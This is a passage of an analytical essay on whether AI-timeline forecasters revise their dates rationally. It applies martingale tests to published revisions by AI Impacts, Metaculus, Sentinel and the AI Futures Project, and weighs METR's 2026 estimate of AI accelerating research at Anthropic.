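Uncertainty rose from 0.09 to 0.25, a reduction of −0.16. The forecaster moved 0.215 more than the rule predicts on average, which looks like a failure. But suppose that at each step the only alternative was news that ruled the event out. The martingale rule then fixes the probability of each possible history.

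| Forecasts | Chance of this history | Sum of squared changes | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 0% | 50.0% | 0.010 | 0.09 |
| 10%, 20%, 0% | 21.4% | 0.050 | 0.09 |
| 10%, 20%, 35%, 0% | 8.6% | 0.155 | 0.09 |
| 10%, 20%, 35%, 50% | 20.0% | 0.055 | −0.16 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 0.040 | 0.04 |

The averages match exactly, so a perfectly rational forecaster would follow the suspicious path one time in five.

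A single path can show that someone revised too much only if it has very large swings. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of producing a sum of squared changes above 2.69, and their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. Reaching even the lower figure would take more than five swings of 50 percentage points each. No single path can show that someone revised too little. For their more sensitive test, which pools many forecasts, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3. That would take about 55 paths like the one from 10% to 50%, and hardly anyone has published that many probabilities about AI.

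The test is practical where data are plentiful. Between 2011 and 2014, more than 3,000 people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and their forecasts moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who revised too much on one question tended to do so on others, so excess movement seems to be a lasting trait. In large sports betting markets, movement nearly equalled the fall in uncertainty.

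However, this test detects drift back toward 50%, whereas critics usually accuse AI forecasters of drifting steadily toward earlier arrival. A forecaster whose probabilities always rose from 50% to 75% would pass, even though anyone could predict the next change. To detect a bias toward late dates, it is better to average the changes over many separate questions and check whether the average is zero.

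### Median years follow different rules

Most people publish a median year instead of a probability, and a rational forecaster's median year can drift predictably. Suppose transformative AI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year. The median wait is

ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5 years

At the start of 2026 the median date is therefore mid-2039. If AI doesn't arrive in 2026, the median wait is still 13.5 years, so the median date moves to mid-2040. It moves a year later every year without arrival, although the forecaster has learned nothing surprising. The probability of arrival by the end of 2040 also changes, but its expected value stays the same. It starts at 53.7%, and a year later there is a 95% chance that it has fallen to 51.2% and a 5% chance that it has jumped to 100%, which average to 53.7%.

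New evidence can also move a median in a predictable direction. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance to arrival in 2030 and a 40% chance to arrival in 2060, the median is 2030. When the forecaster learns which year is right, the median will either stay at 2030 or move to 2060, so on average it moves 12 years later.

A rational forecaster's average year is a martingale, as their probabilities are, so its changes should not be predictable. But Augenblick and Rabin show that no amount of movement in an expected value can prove irrationality by itself, because we don't know the range of possible outcomes. A series that jumps repeatedly between 0.01 and 0.99 is very strange if the outcome must be 0 or 1, but quite ordinary if it could lie anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000. We can test only forecasters who publish a full distribution, by checking whether the squared changes in their average year match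 the fall in the distribution's variance.

### How far the published dates have moved

The largest revisions in years are not always the largest changes of mind. If we assume a constant yearly chance, we can estimate what probability the old forecast gave to arrival by the new median date:

earlier chance = 1 − 0.5^(years from the old forecast to the new median / years from the old forecast to the old median)

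The new forecast gives that date 50%, so the last column shows where each rise to 50% began.

| Forecast | Old median | New median | Earlier chance of arrival by the new median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2060 (in 2022) | 2047 (in 2023) | 37% |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labor | 2164 (in 2022) | 2116 (in 2023) | 37% |
| Metaculus, general AI | about 2070 (in 2020) | 2031 (in December 2024) | 14% |
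| Sentinel, superhuman AI | 2031 | about 2028 (in November 2026) | 22% |

These percentages are rough because real forecasts aren't based on a constant chance. Still, the 13-year and 48-year moves in the AI Impacts surveys are both about 13 percentage points, and Sentinel's three-year move is more than twice as large.

The AI Impacts surveys show a shift in the profession's opinion, but they can't show whether particular researchers changed their minds, because each survey recruited afresh. The 2023 survey also invited researchers from more conferences than the 2022 one. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys, which is an obvious reason for a real change of opinion. From 2016 to 2022, the HLMI median had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. Even that suggests respondents had come to see HLMI as somewhat closer, because if they had assumed the same constant yearly chance in both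 surveys, the median would have moved six years later.

The Metaculus figures come from Todd's March 2025 review of expert forecasts. The question requires a single system to do several things, including assembling a model car, so the figures aren't comparable with forecasts of automated research. By the rule for rising forecasts, someone who starts at 14% should reach 50% at most 28% of the time. The Metaculus crowd's move was unusual, but a run of surprising news could easily have caused it.

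Sentinel is a group of forecasters who watch for global catastrophes. In November 2026, Nextgov/FCW reported its new forecast in an article titled *'I was seriously wrong'*. The size of the change depends on where within each year the medians fell. The table assumes that they fell mid-year and that Sentinel kept its old forecast until November.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is more useful in one respect, because it surveyed the same people more than once. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists how much AI would affect society by 2040. They answered on Nate Silver's scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), 8 a technology of the century (such as electricity), and 9 a technology of the millennium (such as agriculture). The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and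 the public's from 7.18 to 7.25.

Of the panelists, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. News that everyone finds surprising should push most people the same way, so this split suggests that nine months of AI progress had not greatly surprised the panel. But the question measures AI's importance in a fixed year, not its arrival date. The panel first gave dates for AGI under the present definition in spring 2026, with medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, so there are no earlier dates to compare them with.

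### One group's revisions in both directions

The AI Futures Project has explained its forecast revisions in more detail than anyone else, and they have moved both earlier and later. Astral Codex Ten reported that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing *AI 2027*.

| Date of revision | Forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|
| By April 2025 | Kokotajlo, intelligence explosion | 2027 to 2028 |
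| December 2025 | The group's new model, full coding automation | 3 to 5 years later than its old model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland, Automated Coder | early 2032 to mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | All the group's forecasts | slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo, superhuman AI researcher | from 50% before 2029 to likely during 2027 |

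An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This milestone is slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder of *AI 2027*, for which Lifland's median had been 2030. Over the year to April 2026, Lifland therefore shifted his forecast about two years later, then reversed most of that shift.

Such a revision can come from new evidence about the world, a new method of turning evidence into a date, or a new definition of the event. The December 2025 revision came largely from a change in method. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the delay to a lower estimate of how far AI would speed up research before it had fully automated coding.

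The April 2026 revision mixed evidence and judgment. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists new results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and a new version of METR's time-horizon measure. Kokotajlo also shortened the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and reduced the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years of human work to one. A calculation shows how much each change matters. It starts from the April 2026 record of 1.5 hours, counts 2,000 hours as a working year, and keeps the doubling time constant.

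| Doubling time | Horizon required | Doublings needed | Months needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 12.0 | 66 |
| 4 months | 3 years | 12.0 | 48 |
| 4 months | 1 year | 10.4 | 42 |

The faster doubling time accounts for about three quarters of the shift, and it is based mostly on measurements. The rest comes from the lower requirement, which Kokotajlo adopted because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. No measurement showed that one year of human work is the right threshold. The group's actual model lets doublings speed up, so its dates were earlier and moved less, but their shift also came partly from measurements and partly from judgment.

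Changes of definition are the easiest to overlook. In August, Lifland and colleagues decided that all their forecasts would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Until then they had been unclear about whether to allow for government action to slow AI down, and some of them had assumed the opposite of what their documentation implied. Removing possible delays from a forecast makes its date earlier even if nobody has learned anything about AI. In November the headline milestone also changed, from an Automated Coder to a superhuman AI researcher, so comparing the April forecast of 2028 with the November forecast of 2027 would understate the change. Kokotajlo's August forecast is a better comparison because it was for the same researcher milestone. It gave a 50% chance before 2029, which implies about a one-in-three chance by the end of 2027 if the yearly chance is constant. The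 November forecast put that chance above one half.

### The November 2026 surprise

The biggest reason for the November revision was METR's study of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The doubled pace METR reported was for well-defined tasks, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

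The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attributed to AI is what one gets by treating the causes as factors that multiply together:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

If the speed-up was real, the group's August model did very badly. It had put the chance below 4% even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. A 4% forecast of an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible.

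A 1.7-fold speed-up is also more than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's progress depends on training compute as well as better algorithms. If compute grew no faster than before, doubling the overall pace would require algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labor has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms:

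2² = 4 to 3² = 9 times as much effective labor

Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the current figure is about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimated about twelve. The agreement somewhat supports METR's result, though Cotra stresses that the calculation is very uncertain, and the staff could be overestimating their own productivity.

### How solid the evidence was

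METR's estimate is much less certain than a benchmark score. Lorica notes that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, its share would be only 1.4^0.8, or about 1.3. Outsiders also can't check the most important reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, who works at METR but saw only the public version, adds that the redactions cover METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause of the acceleration.

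This uncertainty should soften the verdict on the August model. Suppose a rival model had given a 1.7-fold speed-up a 25% chance. If we knew the speed-up was real, the odds in favor of the rival would rise by a factor of 0.25/0.04, or about six. But all we have is an estimate. Suppose METR would report a figure this high 80% of the time if the speed-up was real, and 20% of the time if it wasn't. The chance that each model gave to such a *report* is then

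rival: 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 35%

August model: 0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.2 ≈ 22%

The odds in favor of the rival rise by a factor of only 1.6. The error rates are invented, but the report would have to be very reliable to count against the model as strongly as one would expect from the 4%.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the new evidence into a date for a superhuman AI researcher.

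| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending recent gains in AI's judgment about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per point on an index of AI capabilities | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only the runs of the existing model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

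The dates agree quite well, but several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so an error in that data would affect them all. The last method is the most orthodox, because Bayes' rule requires discarding simulated futures that contradict the evidence. It is fragile here because, with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 400 of every 10,000 futures would remain, all from the extreme end of a model that had just failed. When the group also required the remaining runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the runs that reach 1.7.

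The group was open about much of this. It published quickly because it considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modeling might contain errors, though it thought they were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. It said that staff estimates might be too optimistic. It also tried to find out why its model had been wrong, but called that analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm answer. That matters most for the new date, because until the forecasters know which assumption failed, they can't be sure they have removed it from the revised forecast.

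In the same month, Naam calculated that time horizons estimated from models' general capability scores were 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The 2027 date depends on progress on well-defined tasks carrying over to research as a whole, and this gap is a reason to doubt that it will. It doesn't refute METR's finding, which concerned the pace of improvement at a different company.

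### Correctable bias or surprising news?

Forecasters who keep moving their dates earlier may be repeating the same mistake, in which case we should move their current dates earlier still. But they could also be revising as good forecasters do when the news is surprising.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known argument for the first view in a 2023 essay, *Predictable Updating about AI Risk*. People often accept in the abstract that AI will become very capable, but grow worried only when they see it happen. Carlsmith argued that if they can foresee that reaction, they should be more worried now. He was writing about the danger from AI, but the same reasoning applies to when transformative AI will arrive. Suppose someone in 2025 thought AI had a 50% chance of solving a famous mathematical problem within two years, and would give transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2035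 if it succeeded. That person should already have given transformative AI at least a 30% chance of arriving by 2035, even if failure would have reduced the chance to zero.

The argument depends on trusting one's future judgment. If I expect to panic next year after an impressive demonstration, I can predict my revision without having a reason to make it now. If I can foresee changing my mind, either my present view or my future one is mistaken, and deciding which requires a further argument.

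Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, applies the first view to November 2026. Mowshowitz argues that many of the revisions came from people who should have revised earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their fast internal progress for months. The argument has some support. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that an April survey of Anthropic's staff had put the speed-up in coding at about four times, yet Kokotajlo's own median estimate was two. But Kokotajlo had a reason to go lower, because an earlier METR study had measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought that figure was too low. Choosing a number between the two was not obviously a mistake at the time, since the survey figure may have been inflated and the study may have been biased.

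Mowshowitz also warns that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The same person can both overreact and underreact. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, based on an experiment and data from betting and financial markets. A forecaster with this tendency would change dates after every minor model release but take several revisions to account fully for an important result.

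The case that surprising news drove the revisions is strongest for the AI Futures Project, which moved to later dates in 2025 and to earlier ones in 2026. Other forecasters also moved to later dates in 2025. Redwood Research concluded in August 2025 that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough large enough to break the existing trend. Forecasters with a fixed bias toward late dates would be unlikely to make their dates even later. Davidson, who revised strongly toward earlier dates in November, says that AI was speeding up research much more than expected and also improving faster. METR's estimate was not public before that month.

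We can learn little from the number of people who revised their dates in November, because many were responding to the same METR report. Their changes are closer to one surprise than to a dozen. Even for one forecaster, three moves in a row toward earlier dates are modest evidence of bias. If a biased forecaster would make each move with 80% probability and an unbiased one with 50%, three independent moves favor bias by a factor of 0.8³/0.5³, or about four. If a single trend caused all three, they count as one move and the factor is 1.6.

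On their own, the revisions are a weak reason to suspect bias. They are stronger evidence when combined with the milestone forecasts, which were also mostly too low, but the two sets of evidence overlap heavily because the same advances in AI caused many of the misses and many of the revisions. A small further shift toward earlier dates seems defensible for forecasters who have moved only in that direction. It is harder to justify for the AI Futures Project, which has already made a large one based on an estimate that few people can check.

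Anyone who thinks a forecaster's revisions are predictable can test that belief by predicting the next one. For example, before the AI Futures Project's first update of 2027, a critic could write down the probability they expect the group to give to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028. If the group now says 70% and the critic expects 80%, the critic is claiming to know something the group has failed to use. One correct guess could be luck. But if the critic's predictions were consistently closer to the group's next number than its current number was, over many upward and downward revisions, that would show the group's forecasts were not a martingale.
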